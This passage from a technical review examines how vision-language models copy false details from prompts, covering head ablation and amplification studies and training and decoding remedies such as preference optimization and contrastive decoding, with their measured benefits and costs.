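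The experiment also confirms that attention maps can miss important heads. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the classified heads give 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention to the image when the question is about the image. In PaliGemma, their attention barely changes, though removing them has at least as large an effect. They must therefore draw different information from the same positions depending on the question. The same could be true of PIH heads whose maps show no peak at the prompt's number.

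### Amplifying single heads

Hua and colleagues tested attention heads on a task where the model reports either an image or a false caption beside it. They multiplied a head's output at the last position of the prompt by a factor α between −10 and 10. A factor of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 is zero ablation at that position, and 10 greatly amplifies the head's effect. They tried this in Qwen2.5-VL on 100 mismatched pairs from Pascal VOC, asking about both the image and the caption in each pair.

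Some attention heads, which Hua and colleagues call promotion heads, favour either the image or the caption regardless of the question. Router heads favour whichever source the question is about. The table shows the accuracy when the researchers multiply the output of one head of each type by 10.

| Question and dataset | Original (%) | Router head L11H14 (%) | Image head L19H26 (%) | Caption head L13H26 (%) |
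|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, Pascal VOC | 91.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
| Image, CIFAR-10 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 24.8 |
| Caption, Pascal VOC | 86.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |
| Caption, CUB-Color | 78.1 | 73.2 | 43.5 | 95.6 |

Amplifying the image head leads to better answers about the image but much worse answers about the caption, so it shifts the model toward the image without improving its ability to tell the two sources apart. Amplifying the router head improves both kinds of answers on Pascal VOC, but lowers accuracy on CUB-Color captions.

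Even with the strongest intervention, the model correctly reports fewer than half of the tiny CIFAR-10 images, so no single head in this test can make up for such weak visual evidence. Multiplying a head's output by 10 also takes the network far outside its normal operation. The test therefore shows that a head can shift the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much that head contributes at its normal strength.

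The heads affect the model's internal vectors as well as its final choice of word. Amplifying the image head makes these vectors group more closely by image label, relative to caption label, on all five datasets, and amplifying the caption head does the opposite.

### Encoding the image and acting on it

When a model's answer contradicts the image, the model may have encoded the image too weakly, or encoded it well and then followed something else. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. Like Lietzow and colleagues, they study conflicts between an image and learned expectations, so their results apply to PIH only by analogy.

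They measure how far a model's internal vectors move when an altered image replaces the ordinary one, for example a blue banana instead of a yellow one. If weak encoding caused the errors, the vectors should move less when the model gives the expected answer (yellow) than when it reports what the image shows (blue). In each of ten models, the average distances in the two cases differ by no more than about 20 per cent, in either direction. The distance predicts which answer the model gives with an AUC of 0.528, which means that a randomly chosen correct answer has a larger distance than a randomly chosen error 52.8 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

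The distance includes every difference between the two sets of vectors, even those unrelated to the disputed colour. It therefore shows that the model registers a change of image, but not that the colour is equally easy for the model to use when it succeeds and when it fails.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also patched whole vectors instead of the outputs of single heads. Replacing the vectors at all positions changed the answer, but replacing only the vector at the last position did not. Lietzow and colleagues, however, could switch the answer by patching the last position in later layers. They kept the image fixed and changed the question, so they only needed to transfer the choice between two sources. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had to transfer the contents of a different image, which are spread over many image tokens.

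Another possible explanation is that image tokens get little attention because their keys fit the queries poorly, whatever the image shows. *MaLoRA* (2025) argues that image keys fall outside the language backbone's usual distribution of keys, and that this systematically shifts attention towards text.

Measurements in *Process then Retrieve* (2026) fit this account. In PaliGemma2-10B, the average share of attention from text positions is 0.0923 per text token and 0.000255 per image token, a ratio of about 360. Image positions also attend more to each text token than to each image token, on average by a factor of about 120. The averages imply roughly 8 text tokens and 1,024 image tokens, so the text tokens together receive about three-quarters of the attention from text positions and about half of the attention from image positions.

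The keys may not be the cause of a large difference in attention per token between text and image, since an image spreads its content over far more tokens than a short prompt. *When Language Overrules* (2025) finds that the dominance of text in attention tends to vary with the number of non-text tokens. In late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image receives 54.4 per cent of all attention to the input, even though the paper's index shows strong text dominance. When examples for LLaVA-1.5-7B are sorted by this index, the study finds that the model neglects the image most where removing it would do most harm, which is hard to explain as a sensible allocation of attention.

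Poorly fitting keys would weaken the influence of every image, so the effect should appear in the image's measured evidence or in its weight under the additive rule. They would not explain why a model corrects the prompt for three flowers but follows it for seven. Their relation to PIH heads is also unclear, because nobody has moved the image keys in those heads and checked whether the model stops copying the prompt's number.

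### Copying in text-only models

The two PIH heads with the greatest effect in the Qwen2-based models probably formed before the models were trained on images, so it is natural to compare them with copying heads in text models. The best known of these are induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) linked to a model's ability to learn from its context. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token.

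Later ablations support the link. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) sets all induction heads to zero in models that must learn artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then perform at chance, and one with 3 billion does only slightly better. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads of other kinds has little effect.

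Induction could explain an answer that begins "The purple banana", since "the" also precedes "purple" in the prompt. It fits "The banana is purple" less well, because "is" does not precede "purple" there. A head in layer 0 also cannot be an induction head by itself, because it would need information about which token came before "purple", and there is no earlier layer to add it. At most, L0H3 and L0H6 could supply that information to a later head such as L11H15.

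*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports that ablating the heads that copy token by token makes models paraphrase text they would otherwise repeat word for word, because the heads that copy meaning still work. If PIH heads were only token-copying heads, removing them should turn "The purple banana" into "The banana is purple". But neither LLaVA-OneVision nor Janus-Pro switched much to the second form, so PIH heads must affect the copied content as well as the wording.

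They are not essential for all copying, either. The CalTech101 check by Rudman and colleagues was a copying task in which models had to repeat the sentence "There is a(n) [object] in the image" if the picture contained the object. After the ablation, LLaVA-OneVision still did this correctly in 100 per cent of cases, Janus-Pro in 99 and Qwen2-VL in 96. General damage to copying is therefore less likely than one might infer from the names of the two other benchmarks, though the check doesn't test whether the models can still repeat a correct number.

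In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish induction from "parroting", which promotes earlier words even when no matching word comes before them. They put an irrelevant sentence such as "Computers are useful" before a question about the capital of Germany. This reduces support for the correct answer, "Berlin", even though the sentence names no other capital.

The researchers look for heads that attend to the irrelevant sentence and contribute less to the correct answer. In these "intrusion heads", the sentence adds support for words like "Computers" but barely reduces support for "Berlin". Most of the lost support for "Berlin" comes from the question contributing less. Copying a distracting word and losing the correct answer are therefore partly separate effects within the same heads.

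To counter both, Kukreja and colleagues block these heads' attention from the last position to the irrelevant text. Let P be the part of a head's output that comes from the blocked text, U the part from everything else, and a the share of attention on the blocked text. Since the remaining weights must again sum to 1, the output changes by

$$o^{\text{mask}}-o=-P+\frac{a}{1-a}\,U.$$

If 60 per cent of the attention was on the blocked text, the mask removes P and makes U 2.5 times as large. Kukreja and colleagues also apply each change separately. Removing P accounts for most of the drop in support for the distracting words, and amplifying U increases support for the correct answer.

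Blocking about ten heads restores an average of 57 per cent of the lost accuracy across four tasks. Blocking twenty, some of which also retrieve useful information, restores only 30 per cent. As with Qwen2-VL's PIH heads, removing more heads can make the result worse.

Kukreja and colleagues did not test models that take images, and an irrelevant sentence, unlike a false number, does not propose a competing answer. Their method would still suit the open question of whether ablating PIH heads weakens the prompt's influence or strengthens the image's. For a head that attends to both, researchers could block attention to only the prompt's number, then remove the number's contribution without redistributing the attention, and compare how many answers change from "four" to "three" in each case.

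### The experiments side by side

Golovanevsky contributed to three of the studies in the table (on PIH heads, slant and stored knowledge). Rudman contributed to two of these, on PIH heads and stored knowledge. The results of Jiang and colleagues are therefore most useful as an independent test of whether particular heads carry a false premise.

| Study | Task | Source of conflict | Intervention | Models | Result |
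|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudman and colleagues | Describe objects | False number in the prompt | Mean ablation of 3 or 10 heads | Three VLMs, 7B | Copied numbers fall by 84–97% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Answer questions about absent objects | False presupposition | Patching to rank heads, zero ablation of 30–64 | Five VLMs, 7–8B | Errors fall by 15–49%; removing resisting heads increases them |
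| Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues | Estimate slant | No false claim; answers cluster at a few angles | Mean ablation of one head at a time | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2-VL-7B | No head removes the clustering |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Give an object's usual colour | Image against stored knowledge | Patching to rank heads, zero ablation of 8–24 | Five VLMs, 3–10B | 68–96% of knowledge answers flip to the image's colour |
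| Hua and colleagues | Report the image or the caption | False caption | Multiplying one head's output by up to 10 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy changes by up to 35 points |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Report an altered image | Image against learned expectations | Patching whole vectors | VLMs from a set of ten | Patching all positions works, the last alone does not |
| Kukreja and colleagues | Answer text questions | Irrelevant text | Blocking attention in about 10 heads | Four text-only models, 7–8B | 57% of lost accuracy returns |

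## Training and decoding methods that reduce the error

Researchers who know which attention heads carry a false number can turn those heads off. Most work on reducing hallucination instead retrains the model or changes how it chooses each word. Much of this work uses neutral questions or captions, which contain no false statements. The few tests with misleading prompts also provide evidence about the cause, because a method should help only if it changes the step where the error arises.

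### Making pairs of good and bad answers

A model that invents an answer about an absent object will often correct itself when told that the object is absent. In *Antidote*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this to create training data. They might generate a picture of a speedboat with no bridge behind it, ask the model about the bridge, and then repeat the question with a hint that no bridge is present. They train the model to prefer the corrected answer to the original one, but leave out the hint so that it has to learn the correction from the image and the question alone. When they trained only on questions with false presuppositions, the model became overly cautious, so they added questions about objects that are present.

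Khayatan and colleagues build on this approach in HalluVL-DPO. They use GPT-5-mini to turn about 30,000 web captions into instructions for an image generator and to list objects that would suit each scene but should be missing from the image. They then filter the generated images with Grounding DINO, the detector they also use for HalluScope, which leaves about 27,500. The questions about these images presuppose an object, ask whether it is present, or request a description.

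When a prompt contains a false presupposition, a correct hint produces the preferred answer. When an object is present, a false hint that it is missing produces the rejected answer. The researchers keep a pair only if a sentence-embedding model shows that the two answers differ enough in meaning. The hints work because the model tends to accept claims in its prompt, which is the weakness the researchers want to correct. A false hint that makes the model deny a visible object causes prompt-induced hallucination in reverse.

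Using hints to generate descriptions can make the preferred ones much shorter than the rejected ones, because a model can avoid false statements by writing less. When only one description in each pair was written with a hint, Qwen2-VL's preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and its rejected ones 185. Training on only these pairs shortened the model's captions by more than 70 per cent. Khayatan and colleagues therefore also make pairs in which both descriptions are written with a hint, which brings the averages to 106 and 103 tokens. For some questions about objects that are in the image, GPT-5-mini writes a rejected answer that changes only a detail, such as the colour of the lights on a skyscraper.

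### The weighted loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a training method that makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Khayatan and colleagues add a weight to each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\log\sigma\big(\beta(r_+-r_-)\big)\big],$$

$$r_+=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)},\qquad r_-=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}.$$

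Here x is the image and question, y₊ is the preferred answer, and y₋ is the rejected one. The model in training assigns the probabilities π_θ, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns π_ref. So r₊ measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β is a constant set to 0.1, and E is the average over all pairs.

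To set the weight w, GPT-5-mini first scores each pair of answers. A pair scores 1 if the answers mean almost the same, 2 if they mention the same objects with different details, and 3 if one mentions an object that the other does not. The researchers then divide each score by the average for its question type. In some pairs with a score of 2, both answers are bad, because even the preferred one treats the absent object as present.

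Suppose the image shows a table without a chair and the question is "What is the color of the chair?" The original model gives "There is no chair" a log-probability of −12 and "The chair is brown" −4. At the start of training, r₊ and r₋ are both zero, so σ is 0.5 and its negative logarithm is 0.69. If the pair scores 3 and the average score is 2.4, the weight is 1.25 and the loss is 0.87. Later in training, the log-probabilities might be −6 and −10. Then r₊ is 6, r₋ is −6, and β times their difference is 1.2. With the same weight, the loss is 0.33.

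The loss would also be 0.33 if the preferred answer stayed at −12 and the rejected one fell to −16. "Brown" would then be less likely, but the denial would be no more likely than before, and the model might answer "white". A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model corrects the question.

Each model trains on 20,000 samples, about the number at which improvement on false presuppositions levels off. Training takes up to six hours on one graphics card. It adjusts only the language backbone, through small added matrices, so any gain must come from how the backbone uses the image, not from a better vision encoder.

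### Gains and costs

Khayatan and colleagues compare their method with visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which needs no training, and with Antidote. They use their own version of Antidote because the original training data are not public. All figures are percentages, and the HalluScope results are averages over its two subsets.

| Model and method | Present object recognized | Plausible absent object rejected | False presupposition rejected | CP-Bench, false rejected | CP-Bench, true accepted |
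|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.85 | 58.50 | 5.85 | 0.54 | 100 |
| with VCD | 86.50 | 55.87 | 7.68 | 1.76 | 100 |
| with Antidote, original settings | 93.68 | 60.05 | 39.91 | 27.70 | 90.27 |
| with Antidote, tuned settings | 94.85 | 53.90 | 81.78 | 78.51 | 70.54 |
| with HalluVL-DPO, unweighted | 87.35 | 76.50 | 83.54 | 71.22 | 75.54 |
| with HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 84.30 | 81.28 | 84.65 | 73.51 | 72.43 |
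| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.32 | 85.33 | 57.96 | 19.19 | 87.97 |
| with VCD | 93.68 | 80.57 | 58.36 | 23.78 | 88.36 |
| with HalluVL-DPO, unweighted | 93.40 | 83.25 | 80.40 | 63.38 | 75.27 |
| with HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 92.03 | 84.82 | 82.83 | 75.00 | 69.59 |

After training with the weighted loss, LLaVA-1.5 rejects 84.65 per cent of false presuppositions, up from almost none, and Qwen2-VL rejects 82.83 per cent, up from 57.96. Most of this gain comes from preference training, since the weighting adds only one to two and a half points on HalluScope.

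The drawbacks are also large. LLaVA-1.5 accepted every true presupposition in CP-Bench before training but rejected more than a quarter of them afterwards. It also recognized fewer of the objects that were present, and its score on the perception part of MME, a general benchmark, fell by 12 per cent. Qwen2-VL kept its MME score and most of its object recognition, but it also rejected many true presuppositions after training.

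Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users make false assumptions. If both kinds of error count equally and the questions resemble those in CP-Bench, training improves LLaVA-1.5 overall only when more than about 27 per cent of questions contain a false presupposition, and Qwen2-VL only when more than about 25 per cent do. In ordinary use the share is probably much lower. Equal counting will not suit every application, because an invented finding in a medical image, for example, may do more or less harm than a wrongly denied one.

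### Seeing better or denying more

A model that simply says "no" more often will reject more absent objects and miss more present ones. Signal detection theory separates this change from a real improvement in telling the two apart. Its measure of discrimination is

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(h)+\Phi^{-1}(c),$$

where h is the share of present objects that the model recognizes, c is the share of absent objects that it rejects, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Under the theory's assumptions, a mere shift towards "no" lowers h, raises c and leaves d′ unchanged. The values below come from applying the formula to the published percentages.

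On direct questions about present and plausible absent objects, d′ rises from 1.85 to 1.90 for LLaVA-1.5 after weighted training and falls from 2.55 to 2.44 for Qwen2-VL. Neither model becomes noticeably better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones.

In another experiment, Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on either 9,000 pairs that all scored 2 or 9,000 that all scored 3. The preferred answer is more often a denial in the pairs that scored 3. Training on those pairs gave lower recognition of present objects than training on the score-2 pairs (74.65 per cent against 88.40) but higher rejection of plausible absent objects (88.95 per cent against 74.82). The choice of pairs moved the threshold for saying "no" but hardly affected discrimination, since d′ was 1.89 with the score-3 pairs and 1.86 with the score-2 pairs.

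Questions with presuppositions give a different result. On CP-Bench, Qwen2-VL's d′ rises from 0.30 to 1.19. The original LLaVA-1.5 accepted 100 per cent of the true presuppositions and 99.46 per cent of the false ones, so its answers barely depended on whether the object was in the image. After training, it accepts 72 per cent of the true ones and 26 per cent of the false ones, a gap that a general tendency to deny could not produce.

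The models thus deny objects more often, but they also make better use of the visual information they already had when a question presupposes an object. This supports the view that the presupposition overrides that information. The pairs in which only a detail is wrong also fit this view, because a model cannot tell those answers apart by denying the object. When Khayatan and colleagues replace these pairs with others, performance drops on every benchmark in that comparison.

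After training with Antidote's tuned settings, LLaVA-1.5 rejects 81.78 per cent of the objects that a question presupposes, but only 53.90 per cent of the same objects when asked directly whether they are there. In at least 28 per cent of images, it passes the presupposition question but answers "yes" to the direct one. Some of these cases may occur because the lenient grader also passes answers that never mention the object. Otherwise, the model seems to have learned to respond to the form of the question, often denying the object when asked about a detail. With Antidote's original settings this reversal does not occur, but the model rejects fewer than half as many presuppositions.

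### Why contrastive decoding leaves the false prompt in place

VCD runs the model twice for each new word, once with the original image and once with a blurred or noisy copy. As Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, describe it, the method combines the two sets of logits, the model's scores for each possible word before it converts them into probabilities:

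$$\tilde z=(1+\alpha)\,z^{+}-\alpha\,z^{-}.$$

The scores z⁺ come from the original image and z⁻ from the degraded one, and α sets the strength of the contrast. If a word scores equally well with the degraded image, the model is probably not relying on the image for it. The subtraction therefore favours words that depend on the image.

But both runs contain the same prompt, so a prompt that says "four" raises the score of "four" with the clear image and with the blurred one. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, notes that a word with equal probability in both runs gets no boost from the contrast. It gets no penalty either, so it can keep a lead it already has.

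The additive rule of Barua and colleagues makes this more precise. Assume that both sources have a weight of 1 and that the degraded image provides no evidence at all. The log-odds between the prompt's answer and the image's answer are then e_T + e_V + π₀ in one run and e_T + π₀ in the other. Combining them as VCD does gives

$$\tilde s=(1+\alpha)(e_T+e_V+\pi_0)-\alpha(e_T+\pi_0)=e_T+(1+\alpha)\,e_V+\pi_0.$$

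The text's evidence e_T and the prior π₀ stay the same, and only the image's evidence grows. In the earlier invented example with seven flowers, the prompt contributed 2 and the image −0.4. With no prior and α = 1, the total falls from 1.6 to 1.2, and the model still writes "eight". The answer would change only if α exceeded 4, and an α that large would also magnify any error in the model's reading of the image.

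The results fit this account. With VCD, LLaVA-1.5 rejects 7.68 per cent of false presuppositions, up from 5.85, and Qwen2-VL rejects 58.36 per cent, up from 57.96. The comparison is slightly uneven because Khayatan and colleagues ran VCD with random sampling of words, as its inventors did, while every other method picks the most probable word.

The two runs would have to differ in the false statement instead of the image to cancel the prompt's influence. Context-aware decoding, which Huang also covers, compares runs with and without a passage to strengthen the passage's influence. Reversing the sign of that adjustment would weaken it. But someone would first have to know which words to remove, and a user who knew that could correct the prompt.

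### Remedies without a direct test

Cheng and colleagues propose a more selective method, causal route gating. They split each head's output into the part that comes from image tokens and the part that comes from text tokens. For every new word, they estimate whether each part raises or lowers the word's probability. If the text part raises it and the image part lowers it, they multiply the text part by a factor between 0 and 0.5 in a small number of heads. In the opposite case, the factor is between 0.5 and 1. They leave a head unchanged when both parts have the same effect.

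This approach seems well suited to prompts that state a false number, and it would often leave a correct number alone, because the prompt and the image would then agree. But the five benchmarks in the study measure performance on general questions and captions. One of them, MMHal-Bench, has a category for adversarial objects, but it has only 96 questions across eight categories, so its results provide little evidence about false prompts.

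Gating could also miss the conflict in open answers, because Cheng and colleagues measure support for the chosen word without comparing it with an alternative. A picture of seven flowers may support "eight" better than most other words, so the image part could appear to agree with the prompt. Cheng and colleagues also warn that gating cannot help when the image and text parts share the same error.

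Gating's results on neutral questions are also uncertain. On POPE, which asks whether a named object is present, gating raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 81.37 to 87.71 per cent, but Khayatan and colleagues report 87.55 per cent for the same model without any intervention. The two studies report nearly the same accuracy with VCD (84.66 and 84.64 per cent), so VCD appears to improve accuracy in the first study and reduce it in the second. Most of the apparent gain from gating may also depend on a weak baseline.

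Zhang and colleagues find that instructions to rely on the image or the text move the model's internal vectors in separable directions. Their method identifies such a direction and shifts the vectors along it to change which source the model prefers, without retraining. Their tests include misleading passages that conflict with the image, but the question itself is neutral. In a prompt like "Describe the four waterlilies", the false number is part of the instruction, so reducing the weight of all text might also make the model follow the instruction less well.

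Instructing the model to check the premise would be much simpler than training it. The nearest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who found that models still followed a passage after being warned it might contain errors, and that instructions about which source to use had little effect on Qwen2-VL. None of these instructions was to check an assumption in the question. Khayatan and colleagues don't include such an instruction among their baselines, but it would help to interpret their results. If "First check whether the object is in the image" brought Qwen2-VL close to 83 per cent, that would suggest the model could already make this check when asked, and that training mostly taught it to do so unprompted.

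### Leaving the heads off

Permanent ablation needs no training and adds no computation when the model answers, whereas VCD and route gating roughly double the time it takes to generate each word. Ablation also removed most of the copied numbers in all three models that Rudman and colleagues tested.

Removing heads requires no training, but researchers need images with known answers to find them, and they have to repeat the search for each model because the useful heads and the number that can be safely removed both differ. Training pairs transfer between models more easily. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on pairs from Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-VL on pairs from LLaVA-1.5. Both models improved, though the gains were generally smaller or came with greater drawbacks than when each model was trained on its own pairs.

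Ablation also switches the heads off when the prompt is right. Rudman and colleagues measured how this changes the probability of a correct number, but not how often the model then gives a wrong answer. That rate matters because reducing the error can also harm responses to correct prompts, as when acceptance of true presuppositions fell after preference training.

Nobody has compared the two remedies on the same prompts, although both studies include Qwen2-VL-7B. One could ask the trained version to describe eight forks in a picture of seven, and ask the version with heads L0H3, L0H6 and L11H15 switched off about the logo on a cap that isn't in the picture. If the trained model still copied the number, its training would have taught it to check whether objects are present without weakening the copying of other details. Switching off the same three heads in the trained model would then show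 whether the copying still depends on them.
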